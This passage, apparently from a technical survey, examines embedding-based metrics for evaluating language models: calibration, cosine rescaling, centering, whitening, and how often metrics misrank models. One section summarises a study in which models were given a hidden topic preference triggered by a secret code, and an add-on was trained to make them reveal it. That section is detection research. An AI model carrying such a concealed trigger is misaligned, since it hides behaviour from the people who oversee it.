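Calibration keeps the four responses in the same order but moves model A's average above model B's. The calibration curve is steeper between 0.82 and 0.90 than lower down, so A's one good response gains more than its poor one loses. Rescaling the same raw scores linearly with a baseline of 0.70 keeps B ahead, with an average of 0.37 to A's 0.33.

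If the curve fits these responses, the calibrated averages are the better estimate of how people would rate the two models. Averaging raw cosines assumes that the step from 0.70 to 0.80 represents as much similarity as the step from 0.80 to 0.90. Averages are meaningful only on an interval scale, where equal differences stand for equal amounts. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), a study of search engine metrics, discusses this requirement, which goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens. Raw cosines from an encoder such as e5-base don't meet it, since human ratings rise slowly over part of the cosine range and steeply over the rest.

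An evaluator can check whether a reversal is possible, without fitting a curve, by comparing the share of each model's responses that score above a threshold, for every threshold. If one model's share is never lower than the other's, its scores stochastically dominate, and its average is at least as high under every increasing function, as *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) notes in an appendix. In the example, B has more responses above 0.75 and A has more above 0.85. When the shares cross like this, the ranking depends on how much more the scale values excellent answers than adequate ones.

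Curved calibration has changed the gaps between models. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) had ten language models write diagnoses for patients at a South African hospital and used three of the ten to score all the diagnoses. These judges were about one point stricter than human experts on a scale from 1 to 5, so the researchers calibrated the judges' scores with isotonic regression on 330 expert scores. The variation from best to worst model fell from 29 percent to 13 percent. Calibration raised all the scores, but the maximum was still 5, so the scores ended up closer together. GPT-5.1 ranked first both before and after calibration.

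A single calibration curve can also be wrong for a particular model. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used answers from a base system to calibrate one language model's scores against labels from a stronger model, GPT-5. They then labeled a small sample of answers from each of four other systems and tested whether the average difference between label and calibrated score was zero. Three systems passed. For the fourth, which was told to be unhelpful, the calibrated scores were 0.31 too high on average. They tested judges' scores, but the same check works for cosines. It requires human ratings of a few dozen or a few hundred answers from every model in the comparison. When a model fails, Landesberg and Narayan recalibrate or decline to report its absolute level.

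The effects of the corrections on rankings are as follows:

| Correction | Order of responses | Order of model averages |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map for all models | stays the same | stays the same |
| One increasing curve for all models | stays the same, apart from ties | can change |
| A separate floor or curve for each model | can change between models | can change |

### Mapping cosine to the range from 0 to 1

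Linear maps can affect a ranking after all when an evaluator combines the similarity score with something else. Mishra, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSec-RAN*, trained a language model to answer security questions about O-RAN, an open design for mobile phone networks. A second language model judged each of 313 answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and the encoder BGE-large supplied the cosine between the answer and an expert reference. With *J* for the average judge's score and *c* for the average cosine, the blended score is

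$$B=0.7\,J+0.3\cdot\frac{c+1}{2}.$$

The published values are *J* = 0.713 and *c* = 0.859, which give 0.499 + 0.279 = 0.778, as reported. The arithmetic is correct, but the blend is higher than the judge's score largely because of how the formula treats the cosine. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 makes sense if cosines use the whole range from −1 to 1. Text embeddings rarely have strongly negative cosines, so the lower half of the new scale remains almost empty:

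| Raw cosine | Mapped with (*c* + 1)/2 | Rescaled with a floor of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −2.33 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.859 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If mismatched answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.7, the mapping would turn that into 0.85. They would then add 0.255 to the blended score, compared with 0.279 for the real answers, so the cosine part would add almost the same amount whether or not an answer matched.

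Mishra and colleagues report no null baseline, so the floor is unknown. If it is 0.7, rescaling the cosine before blending would give a blended score of 0.658, which is below the judge's score instead of above it. If it is 0.308, the average similarity Parupudi reports for random texts with BGE-large, the blended score would be 0.738. The right floor probably lies between these two, because answers about attacks on the same kind of network resemble one another more than random texts do. Mishra and colleagues publish the judge's score and the raw cosine separately and base their pass rates on the judge alone, so the inflated blend does not affect which answers pass.

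It does affect Mishra and colleagues' estimate of how much missing training data lowered the score. One of the six types of question was deliberately left out of the training data. Excluding it from the test raises the judge's score by 0.042, to 0.755, but raises the blend by only 0.030, and they use the smaller figure as a direct estimate of the effect. The formula implies that the average cosine was about 0.86 with or without these questions, so the blend's increase is little more than the judge's increase multiplied by 0.7.

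The mapping also halves the influence of the cosine, since a change of 0.1 in *c* becomes 0.05 before weighting. Rescaling against a floor of 0.7 would turn the same change into 0.33. This difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A has a judge's score of 0.70 and a cosine of 0.90, and system B has 0.75 and 0.85. B scores higher with the published formula, by 0.803 to 0.775, but A scores higher with the rescaled cosine, by 0.690 to 0.675. An evaluator who blends scores therefore has to choose the mapping as carefully as the weights.

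## What does changing the vectors correct?

Changing the vectors can correct errors in the order of scores, which rescaling and calibration leave in place. The evaluator transforms every embedding in the same way, for instance by subtracting the average vector, and then computes cosine similarities as usual. The transformation can remove a shared direction or weaken dominant dimensions, but it can also remove information about meaning.

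### Centering three vectors

Centering subtracts the average vector **m** from every vector **v**:

$$\mathbf{v}'=\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{m}$$

Suppose three texts have the vectors A = (4, 1, 0), B = (4, 0, 1) and C = (4, −1, −1). Their average is (4, 0, 0), so centering turns them into (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, −1).

| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.94 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.86 | −0.71 |
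| B and C | 0.86 | −0.71 |

The negative values are partly an artifact of centering. Centered vectors add up to zero, so they can't all point in similar directions. If all *n* vectors have equal lengths after centering, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(*n* − 1), which is −0.5 for three vectors and about −0.001 for a thousand. Centering a large collection on its own average therefore brings the floor close to 0 with almost any encoder, whether or not the scores become more accurate.

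A centered score also depends on the other texts in the collection. If we replace C with (4, 5, 5), the average becomes (4, 2, 2) and the cosine between A and B rises from 0 to 0.8.

A variant removes each vector's whole component along the average direction. With **m̂** for the average vector scaled to length 1,

$$\mathbf{v}'=\mathbf{v}-(\mathbf{v}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{m}})\,\hat{\mathbf{m}}$$

Removing the shared direction from the vectors can reverse the ranking of two answers. In the earlier example, a vague answer close to the shared direction scored 0.83 and a more relevant one scored 0.75. After the direction is removed, the vague answer scores 0 and the relevant one scores 0.3.

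### Stronger repairs

Centering does not change how the variance is distributed, so dominant dimensions keep their influence. Four other methods deal with them.

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, center the vectors and then delete the strongest directions. Principal component analysis finds the direction **u**₁ along which the centered vectors vary most, then the direction **u**₂ of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. Deleting the top *D* of these principal components gives

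$$\mathbf{v}'=(\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{m})-\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot(\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{m})\big)\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

Mu and Viswanath suggest setting *D* to about one hundredth of the number of dimensions, or about 8 for 768-dimensional vectors. They tested older word vectors that ignore context, and found that the strongest directions largely reflected word frequency. Deleting these directions raised the correlation with human ratings of word similarity by an average of 1.7 points out of 100. The correlation rose in all but one of the fourteen comparisons, where it fell from 77.0 to 74.4.

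Standardizing keeps every direction but gives each coordinate the same variance. Timkey and van Schijndel used it against their rogue dimensions. It subtracts each coordinate's average and divides by its standard deviation σᵢ:

$$v'_i=\frac{v_i-m_i}{\sigma_i}$$

In the earlier example, one coordinate is +√3 for half of the texts and −√3 for the rest. It already averages 0, so centering doesn't change it. Two texts with the same sign and nothing else in common score 0.75 before and after centering, but 0.33 after standardizing.

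In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) consider centering sufficient and object that standardizing depends on an arbitrary coordinate system, because rotating a language model's internal vectors wouldn't change what they encode. The objection is reasonable in principle, but in models such as GPT-2 and XLNet the excess variance lies along individual coordinates, and centering can't reduce it.

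Standardizing can miss a strong direction that combines several coordinates. If two standardized coordinates have a correlation of 0.8, for example, the variance is still 1.8 along one diagonal and 0.2 along the other. Whitening corrects this too. Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, describe the steps:

1. Compute the average vector **m** and the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of every coordinate and the covariance of every pair.
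2. Decompose it as Σ = *U*Λ*U*ᵀ. The columns of *U* are the principal components, and Λ contains the variance along each.
3. Transform each vector, written as a row, with

$$\mathbf{v}'=(\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{m})\,U\Lambda^{-1/2}$$

The last step measures each vector along the principal components and divides each value by the standard deviation in that direction. Su and colleagues also tried keeping only the directions with the most variance, such as 256 out of 768, which saves storage. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) applied the same transformation to sentence embeddings.

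BERT-flow, the most elaborate of these repairs, replaces the formula with a trained neural network. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, leave BERT itself unchanged and train a second network *f* that maps its embeddings to a standard Gaussian distribution, a cloud that looks the same in all directions. The network is invertible, so it loses no information. Training maximizes the average over many sentences of

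$$\log p\big(f(\mathbf{v})\big)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(\mathbf{v})}{\partial\mathbf{v}}\right|$$

where *p* is the density of the Gaussian. The first term is largest when embeddings land near the center of the cloud. The second measures how much *f* stretches the space around **v**, and it keeps the network from squeezing all the embeddings into one point.

| Repair | Shared average direction | Strong single coordinate | Strong direction across coordinates |
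|---|---|---|---|
| Centering | removes it | leaves it | leaves it |
| Deleting top components | removes it | deletes it if it is among the top *D* | deletes it if it is among the top *D* |
| Standardizing | removes it | reduces it to average strength | may leave much of it |
| Whitening | removes it | reduces it to average strength | reduces it to average strength |
| BERT-flow | removes it approximately | reduces it approximately | reduces it approximately |

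### What centering has achieved

Brzozowski and Chung compared sets of features that separate training runs had extracted from a model's internal vectors. They worried that a shared offset would make any two sets look alike. To check, they sorted vectors from the middle layer of the language model Pythia-160m into clusters and averaged the cosines between the cluster centers. Centering lowered this average from 0.362 to 0.002. With an image model, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001.

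The drop confirms that the offset caused the high average, but only a comparison with human judgments can show whether the centered cosines are more accurate.

In *Improving Text Generation Evaluation with Batch Centering and Tempered Word Mover Distance*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2020) compared three averages to subtract from each token's vector in BERTScore and similar metrics. Subtracting the average of the vector's own coordinates had almost no effect, because layer normalization keeps that number small. Subtracting the average of the sentence's tokens removed what the tokens share from being in the same sentence, which is often what an evaluator wants to compare. Subtracting the average over the whole corpus worked best. To save computation, Chen and colleagues approximated the corpus average with the average of the current batch, the texts processed together.

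On sentence similarity datasets, batch centering raised the rank correlation with human ratings by 3.0 points on average across metrics and models. For machine translation the results were mixed. The table shows rank correlations, multiplied by 100, for RoBERTa-large:

| Data | BERTScore, raw | BERTScore, centered | Averaged token vectors, raw | Averaged token vectors, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
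| Sentence similarity, 2012–2016 | 57.1 | 61.4 | 60.2 | 66.3 |
| Translations, 2017 | 54.6 | 55.3 | 53.2 | 49.5 |
| Translations, 2018 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 29.7 | 31.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that centering helps all the methods on translations, but on the 2017 data it clearly hurt results with averaged vectors and helped BERTScore little or not at all.

A study of speech shows that a metric can remain poor after centering. Developers of speech generators often measure whether a synthetic voice conveys the right emotion by taking the cosine between its embedding and that of a reference recording. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined this practice in *The False Resonance*, using the encoder emotion2vec. Random pairs of recordings scored between 0.92 and 0.98, so the researchers centered the embeddings by subtracting each dataset's average. They then checked whether a recording with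 the same emotion as the reference scored higher than one with a different emotion, a test that random guessing would pass half the time.

When all three recordings had the same speaker and the same words, the centered metric was right 63 percent of the time on one dataset. When only the recording with the wrong emotion repeated the reference's words, accuracy dropped to 3.4 percent. The scores evidently reflected words far more than emotions. Fine-tuned versions of the encoder agreed with human listeners on 52 to 65 percent of synthetic pairs. Tsai and colleagues note that uncentered embeddings did no better, so centering did not cause these failures.

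### A higher correlation overall, lower ones within groups

Centering can improve a metric's overall correlation while making it worse for the comparisons that matter. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) studied whether a language model's internal vectors reflect differences of opinion between demographic groups. Each of the 169 groups combines two attributes, such as Asian and Hindu, or aged 18 to 29 and Democrat. For each group, Robbani gave Mistral-7B a sentence describing a survey respondent and recorded the resulting vector. If the vectors reflect opinions, groups that answer real surveys differently should have vectors with a large cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between them.

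The vectors shared a strong common direction, and half of the distances were below 0.10. Subtracting the average of all the groups had these effects on the rank correlation between cosine distances and survey differences:

| Pairs of groups compared | Raw | Centered |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.185 | 0.301 |
| Within age and party | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Within education and income | 0.490 | 0.454 |
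| Within race and religion | 0.072 | 0.033 |

The two results are compatible because the overall correlation also depends on how distances in one category compare with those in another. A small invented example has two categories with three pairs each:

| | Survey differences | Raw distances | Centered distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Category 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 4, 6 |
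| Correlation within each category | | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correlation over all six pairs | | −0.54 | 0.89 |

The raw distances have the right order within each category, but they are too large in category 1 and too small in category 2. Centering corrects this, but it also swaps two pairs in each category, so the overall correlation rises even though the correlation within each category falls.

Robbani explains the real result in the same way and rejects centering because the study only needs comparisons within a category. A plausible geometric reason is that the average of all 169 groups is not the center of any one category, so subtracting it can change angles by different amounts in different categories, depending on how far each category lies from that average.

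Language model evaluations can have the same problem, with questions in place of categories. If an evaluator correlates scores with human ratings across all questions at once, a repair may appear to help because it makes the scores for easy and hard questions more comparable, even if it makes the metric worse at ranking answers to the same question. To detect this, the evaluator should compute the correlation separately for each question and average the results.

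### The texts behind the correction

Every repair described here estimates something from a sample of texts, and the choice of texts can decide whether it helps. Li and colleagues and Su and colleagues each fitted their repairs twice, first to sentences from inference datasets and then to the sentences of the test dataset itself, without its human ratings. The table gives the rank correlation with those ratings, multiplied by 100, for the same BERT embeddings:

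| Repair | Fitted to | STS Benchmark | SICK-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.0 | 63.8 |
| BERT-flow | inference datasets | 58.6 | 65.4 |
| BERT-flow | test dataset | 70.7 | 63.1 |
| Whitening | inference datasets | 68.2 | 63.6 |
| Whitening | test dataset | 71.3 | 60.6 |

Fitting to the test dataset turned BERT-flow from slightly harmful to very helpful on the STS Benchmark, but on SICK-R it made both methods worse than leaving the vectors unchanged. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the evaluation's own texts are the best sample to fit to.

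Removing the strongest direction from the vectors of a narrow collection may remove information about the subject its texts share. Mu and Viswanath make this point about an earlier method that removed the strongest direction of each test dataset. In a set of headlines, that direction may encode what news articles have in common. Removing it could help to distinguish two answers about the news, but it would make an answer on another subject harder to detect.

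The number of texts matters much more for whitening than for centering. Suppose the embeddings have length 1 and a floor of 0.75. The average of 25 random texts then typically differs from the true average by about √(0.25/25) = 0.1, while the part of each vector that remains after centering has a length of about 0.5. A few hundred texts are plenty for centering, but whitening in 768 dimensions requires estimating 295,296 separate variances and covariances.

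When there are fewer texts than dimensions, whitening fitted to those texts makes the scores useless. Unless some texts are duplicates, every pair has the same cosine once the directions with no variance are dropped. That cosine is −1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of texts, so whitening the three vectors A, B and C gives −0.5 for each pair. An evaluation the size of SemScore's, with 252 answers from one model and 252 references, has only 504 texts. With a 768-dimensional encoder, every answer would score about −0.002 with its own reference and with every wrong one.

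Small samples may also partly explain the results of *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu, 2024). Simple classifiers were trained on embeddings from eight models, and whitening lowered average accuracy for all eight. With Llama embeddings, which have 4,096 dimensions, accuracy fell from 90 to 61 percent on a set of 3,777 product reviews, but only from 97 to 87 percent on a set of 10,002 sentences. Sample size can't fully explain whitening's poor results, though, because whitening has also done harm when fitted to 100,000 sentences.

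Fitting a repair to each evaluation run also makes scores from different runs incomparable if the runs subtract different averages, as the change from C to (4, 5, 5) showed. Even adding a new model to a leaderboard would change the scores of all the old ones. Centering each model's answers on their own average is worse, because it removes any fault that all the answers share. If a model always gave the same answer, centering would leave only zero vectors, whose cosines are undefined.

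Evaluators can avoid this by estimating the correction once, storing it and using it for every model and run. *Fusion Embedding* (2026), which describes an encoder for text, images, video and audio, standardizes text embeddings this way. A stored correction keeps the scale constant but may not fit a new subject, so evaluators still have to measure the floor on the evaluation's own mismatched answers.

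### When to leave the vectors alone

Recent encoders benefit much less from these repairs than BERT did. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, estimated the average vector of 38 encoders from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. For 35 of the encoders, removing each embedding's component along the average vector worked better on search tasks than subtracting the average vector. They explain that if the estimate has the right direction but the wrong length, subtracting it leaves part of the shared component behind, while removing the whole component works regardless of the estimate's length.

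They also compared milder and stronger repairs on five encoders. The table shows the change in the average benchmark score, in percentage points. The floor is the squared length of the average vector.

| Encoder | Floor | Average direction removed | Centered, top component deleted | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-large-instruct | 0.72 | +0.62 | +0.56 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.58 | +0.69 | +0.87 | −0.64 |
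| BGE-base v1.5 | 0.35 | +0.23 | +0.26 | −1.79 |
| Nomic v1 | 0.35 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.70 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.04 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.64 |

Removing one direction gained less than a point even where the floor was highest, and didn't help where the floor was near 0. Whitening made every encoder worse. It raises the weakest directions to the same strength as the strongest, which is harmful if contrastive training has already given useful directions more weight. Similarly, in Parupudi's removal test, deleting strong directions helped crowded encoders but slightly hurt well-spread ones.

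These figures are only indirect evidence about evaluation scores, because the benchmark consists mainly of classification and search. Forooghi and colleagues tested sentence similarity and found that whitening improved embeddings from BERT and Llama, but not from encoders trained to compare texts or from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Standardizing the embeddings of such an encoder may change very little. In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024), cosines before and after standardizing had a rank correlation of 0.95 to 0.98 for a Sentence-BERT model, but as low as 0.65 for Llama 2.

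Ren and colleagues saw gains mainly when the average vector was longer than 0.5, which corresponds to a floor above 0.25. They identified this threshold after seeing the results and had deliberately added encoders with long average vectors, so it is only a rough guide. A high floor alone is a weak reason to change the vectors if the scores already rank answers well. Reporting the floor, or calibrating the scores without changing the vectors, makes the scores easier to interpret and doesn't risk losing information. Changing the vectors is more promising when they come from a language model without contrastive training, but even then it is worth adopting only if it improves agreement with human ratings on answers like those in the evaluation.

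## How often do quality evaluations rank language models wrongly?

A metric ranks two language models wrongly when it gives one of them the higher average but human judgment, or another measure that the evaluator has good reason to trust, favors the other. With several models, we can count the pairs in the wrong order. If τ is the Kendall correlation between the metric's ranking and the human one, and neither ranking has ties, the share of pairs in the wrong order is

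$$\frac{1-\tau}{2}$$

A correlation of 0.8, for example, means that 10 percent of the pairs are in the wrong order.

Aynetdinov and Akbik tested their metric on twelve models, and Krishnappa and colleagues tested theirs on five. Those are far too few models to estimate an error rate for language model evaluations in general. Machine translation researchers compare metrics with human rankings every year in the WMT metrics task, but an error rate from translation would not carry over directly to language models' answers. The source sentence largely fixes what a correct translation says, while many different answers to a question can be good. Any overall rate would also depend on which models are compared, since ranking errors are rarer when the models differ greatly in quality.

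Some wrong rankings are due to chance, and more test questions make these rarer. Suppose that model A's true lead over model B is a tenth of the standard deviation of their score differences on individual questions. If the average difference is normally distributed across tests, B will come out ahead in 16 percent of tests with 100 questions, but in fewer than 0.1 percent of tests with 1,000. More questions do not correct bias. If a metric ranks the worse model first because it favors short answers, a larger test makes that wrong ranking more certain.

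### Twelve models of very different quality

SemScore, the metric of Aynetdinov and Akbik, put 4 of 66 pairs of models in the wrong order, or 6 percent. Their published rankings also show which pairs these were. The table counts the reversed pairs by the distance between the two models in the human ranking:

| Distance in the human ranking | Number of pairs | Reversed by SemScore | Reversed by BERTScore | Reversed by ROUGE-L |
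|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 place | 11 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 places | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 or more places | 45 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Most of the pairs are easy, and SemScore ranked all of those correctly, but it reversed 27 percent of the pairs of models ranked next to each other. An evaluator choosing between two leading models is usually comparing such neighbors, so the overall error rate of 6 percent is too optimistic for that choice.

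The human ranking may also be unreliable for close pairs. Aynetdinov and Akbik graded only four of the models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, LLaMA and Alpaca) for their study. They took the grades for the other eight, all versions of GPT-3, from an earlier study. SemScore, BERTScore and ROUGE-L all reproduce the human order within each group, so every pair that any of them reversed has one model from each group.

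If the grading standards differed slightly between the two studies, some of these reversals may be errors in the human ranking. Or GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 may have written good answers that resembled the references less, which would be a fault of the metrics. The data are consistent with both explanations. Either way, SemScore's lead over ROUGE-L comes entirely from comparisons between the groups, so it is weak evidence that SemScore is the better metric.

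The three metrics also had high Pearson correlations with the human grades, from 0.933 for ROUGE-L to 0.970 for SemScore. Pearson correlation depends on the size of the differences between models, and it tends to be high when they range from GPT-4 to an untuned LLaMA. Even across this wide range, some metrics ranked many pairs of models wrongly. BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, ranked an untuned GPT-3 first and reversed 17 pairs. DiscoScore, which uses BERT to assess a text's coherence, ranked Alpaca first and reversed 21.

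The accuracy of the ranking also depended on how the encoder pooled its token vectors. Aynetdinov and Akbik repeated the test with the DeBERTa encoder they had used for BERTScore. Averaging its token vectors gave a Kendall correlation of 0.870, but taking only the first token's vector gave 0.756, or about 12 percent of pairs in the wrong order.

### Five similar models on Reddit

Krishnappa and colleagues studied a harder case, models with similar abilities. They collected 132,728 posts from September 2025 on the forum AskReddit, kept the 25,000 with the most comments and drew 15,000 of these at random. Five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered each question in under 50 words. The researchers then dropped every question on which any model had refused or had described itself as an AI, which left 11,528.

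All the questions are newer than the models, so none of the models could have seen the replies in training. The researchers scored each answer against every direct reply to the question, which made 647,973 comparisons per model, and measured the floor with a derangement. The table lists the models from the shortest answers to the longest, with scores out of 100:

| Model | Average words | BERTScore precision | Cosine, all-mpnet-base-v2 | Cosine, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 |
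|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 86.70 | 28.81 | 25.01 |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 86.39 | 28.98 | 25.33 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 85.24 | 28.63 | 25.31 |
| Granite3.1-8B | 32.4 | 84.83 | 28.71 | 25.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 84.79 | 29.20 | 25.19 |
| Mismatched answers, average | | 83.49 | 4.69 | 5.46 |

Cosine similarity clearly separates real answers from mismatched ones but hardly separates the models from each other. With all-mpnet-base-v2, real answers score between 28.6 and 29.2 and mismatched ones score 4.7, a Cohen's d of about 2. Between any two models, d is at most 0.1, where d is the average difference per question divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences are normally distributed, the better-scoring model of a pair is ahead on at most 54 percent of the questions.

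With 11,528 questions, even differences this small can be statistically significant, but the ranking changes with the encoder. Llama comes first with all-mpnet-base-v2 but third with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which puts Falcon first. The two encoders agree on the order of only five of the ten pairs of models, as we would expect by chance.

### A ranking by length

BERTScore precision ranks the models exactly in order of answer length, shortest first, although it seems to do much better at ranking them. Qwen leads both Granite and Llama by a d of about 0.63, which would put it ahead on roughly 74 percent of the questions.

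This is plausible because precision counts only the reply that best covers the answer's tokens. Qwen answered "I was on Facebook" to a question about which app or site people had used just before Reddit. With dozens of replies, one may well say almost the same. Llama answered a question about the least stressful job by naming park ranger and then giving its reasons. A reply of just "park ranger" would match the start of Llama's answer, but the tokens in the explanation would have no real counterpart and would lower the precision.

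Krishnappa and colleagues tested the effect of length with a regression. They pooled the answers of all five models, fitted a straight line that predicts an answer's score from its number of words, and subtracted the prediction from the score. Then they compared the models again:

| Metric | Largest d between two models | After controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.63 | 0.09 |
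| BERTScore F1 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| MoverScore | 0.37 | 0.34 |

MoverScore measures how far the token vectors of one text would have to move to become those of the other. Its score differences between models remain after the control, but it scores matched answers only about 5 to 6 points higher than mismatched ones, compared with 24 points for cosine similarity.

The control for length may also remove real differences in quality. The researchers fitted one line to all the models together, so its slope reflects differences between models as well as differences among each model's own answers. If Qwen's brief answers were better suited to Reddit, the regression would count that advantage as an effect of length. A fairer control would estimate the slope within each model and then apply it to the comparison between models. The drop to 0.09 therefore shows that length could account for nearly the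 whole ranking, but not that the models are equally good.

The mismatched answers are further evidence that Qwen's lead has little to do with the questions. After rescaling, Qwen's F1 is 0.068 above that of Granite, the lowest of the five models. But Qwen's answers also score about 0.06 higher than those of three other models when the researchers pair each answer with the wrong question. Subtracting each model's score on these mismatched pairs would probably remove most of Qwen's lead.

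Which model ranks first also depends on the metric. Qwen ranks first by BERTScore F1, Falcon by ROUGE-L and Llama by cosine similarity with all-mpnet-base-v2, so a publication that reported only one of these metrics could name any of the three as the best model.

### Three language models as judges

Krishnappa and colleagues had no human ratings, so they used three language models, Phi-4, Gemma-3-27B and Yi-1.5-34B, as judges. For 1,000 of the questions, the judges rated all the real and mismatched answers from 1 to 5 on relevance and faithfulness. To rate relevance, they received only the question and the answer. To rate faithfulness, they also received up to 50 replies and judged how well the answer reflected the views in them.

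The judges easily recognized mismatched answers, rating them about 1.2 on average for relevance, compared with 4.07 to 4.59 for real ones. For faithfulness, mismatched answers averaged 1.11 to 1.18 and real ones 2.85 to 3.20. The judges agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.898 for relevance and 0.853 for faithfulness, where 1 is perfect agreement. But these agreement figures include the mismatched answers, which every judge rated low, so they don't measure how well the judges agreed on which of two real answers was better.

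The judges separated the five models only weakly. For faithfulness, the largest d between two models was between 0.10 and 0.16, depending on the judge. For relevance it was between 0.40 and 0.57, but the judges gave higher relevance ratings to the models that wrote longer answers. BERTScore precision favors the models with the shortest answers, and its ranking is almost the reverse of the judges' relevance ranking. This disagreement alone does not show which ranking is wrong.

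It is therefore impossible to say how many of these rankings are wrong. Krishnappa and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent ranking of the five models, so small differences in score could mean either that a metric misses real differences in quality or that the models are about equally good. The judges' faithfulness ratings fit the second explanation, although nobody has checked these judges against human ratings on the same data.

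Krishnappa and colleagues suggest that cosine similarity separates the models weakly because contrastive training pulls related texts together, so five answers on the same topic end up close to one another. They did not test this with an encoder that lacks such training. SemScore, which uses one of the same encoders, all-mpnet-base-v2, ranked twelve models of very different quality almost correctly. That encoder can evidently detect large differences in quality, so the five models probably score nearly the same at least partly because they are similar in quality.

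### When embeddings and a judge agree

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, found that embedding scores led to the same conclusion as a language model judge. They gave models a hidden interest in a topic, such as the NBA, that appeared only when a prompt contained a secret code. They then trained an add-on that makes such a model name its hidden topic. In one baseline, another language model guessed the topic from that model's answers to 20 ordinary questions.

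A judge first rated how close each guess was to the true topic, from 1 to 5. To check the result, the researchers replaced these ratings with the cosine between the embeddings of the guess and the true topic, using text-embedding-3-small. Their method again beat the baselines for all five models.

This was an easy comparison, because the judge's averages for the new method and the 20 questions differed by more than two points for every model. The individual scores agreed less well. Goel and colleagues list the largest disagreements, including these (they converted the cosines to the judge's scale):

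| Guess | True topic | Judge | Embedding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Oracle of Delphi | 5 | 2.73 |
| statistics | Confusion of Correlation and Causation | 4 | 1.63 |
| Halo | Halo Effect in Marketing | 1 | 3.54 |
| Machine Learning | Learning Agility | 1 | 2.58 |

Pythia was the title of the priestess at Delphi, so the first guess is excellent, but it shares no words with the true topic. "Halo" scores higher because it shares a word with the true topic, although the judge found almost no connection. Averages over many guesses can still be right if such errors raise and lower each system's scores equally, but they can be wrong if one system tends to give correct answers in its own words while another repeats words from the reference.

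### Changing the encoder or the metric

A result that holds with several encoders does not depend on the peculiarities of one. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, tested this when comparing two methods of generating test prompts. Both methods asked language models to write prompts that school social workers might give a chatbot. One gave the model a detailed description of the work, and the other, a simpler baseline, gave it a short summary and a few examples. A realism score measured how close the embeddings of the generated prompts were to those of prompts written by social workers.

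The researchers recalculated the scores for 252 sets of prompts with seven encoders. The more detailed method scored higher with every encoder, but the size of its lead varied:

| Encoders | Simple method | Detailed method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four general encoders, average | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| bge-small, e5-small and gte-small, average | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.06 |

The three small encoders probably give such high values because of how the score is defined. A score of 0 corresponds to the distance between the social workers' prompts and random vectors, which point in all directions. An encoder with a high floor does not spread real texts out like that, so even unrelated texts would be much closer to the prompts than random vectors are. Using embeddings of unrelated texts as the zero point would make the scores easier to compare across encoders.

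Encoders that agree with one another may still disagree with people. Truong and colleagues also asked six social workers to review prompts from both methods. Five preferred the detailed method overall, which supports the embedding result. The reviewers also strongly preferred its writing style, but a separate score from style embeddings did not reflect this. Truong and colleagues suspect the reference prompts are the cause, because several social workers wrote and revised them together, so they may not resemble what one person types into a chatbot. If the references are unrepresentative, every encoder could give the same wrong answer.

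*One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of metric. It tested a method intended to make language models' creative writing more varied and original by switching at random between ten system prompts (standing instructions to the model). It compared this method with five others on three models and four datasets, for twelve combinations of model and dataset. It measured diversity with embeddings, shared word sequences and a language model judge.

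The embeddings and the judge agreed well on the main result. The new method beat ordinary sampling in all twelve combinations by embedding diversity and in eleven by the judge's ratings. The two measures agreed much less on which of the six methods gave the most diverse output. Each ranked the new method first in six combinations, but only three combinations were on both lists.

We can't count all of these disagreements as embedding errors. When Chen and colleagues had five language models judge the same outputs, the models agreed only weakly on diversity (alpha = 0.392). The judge also rated outputs at only one sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, while the embedding results cover several. Still, the pattern resembles SemScore's results, in which changing the measure preserves large differences but often changes close rankings.

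### A BERTScore near 0.9

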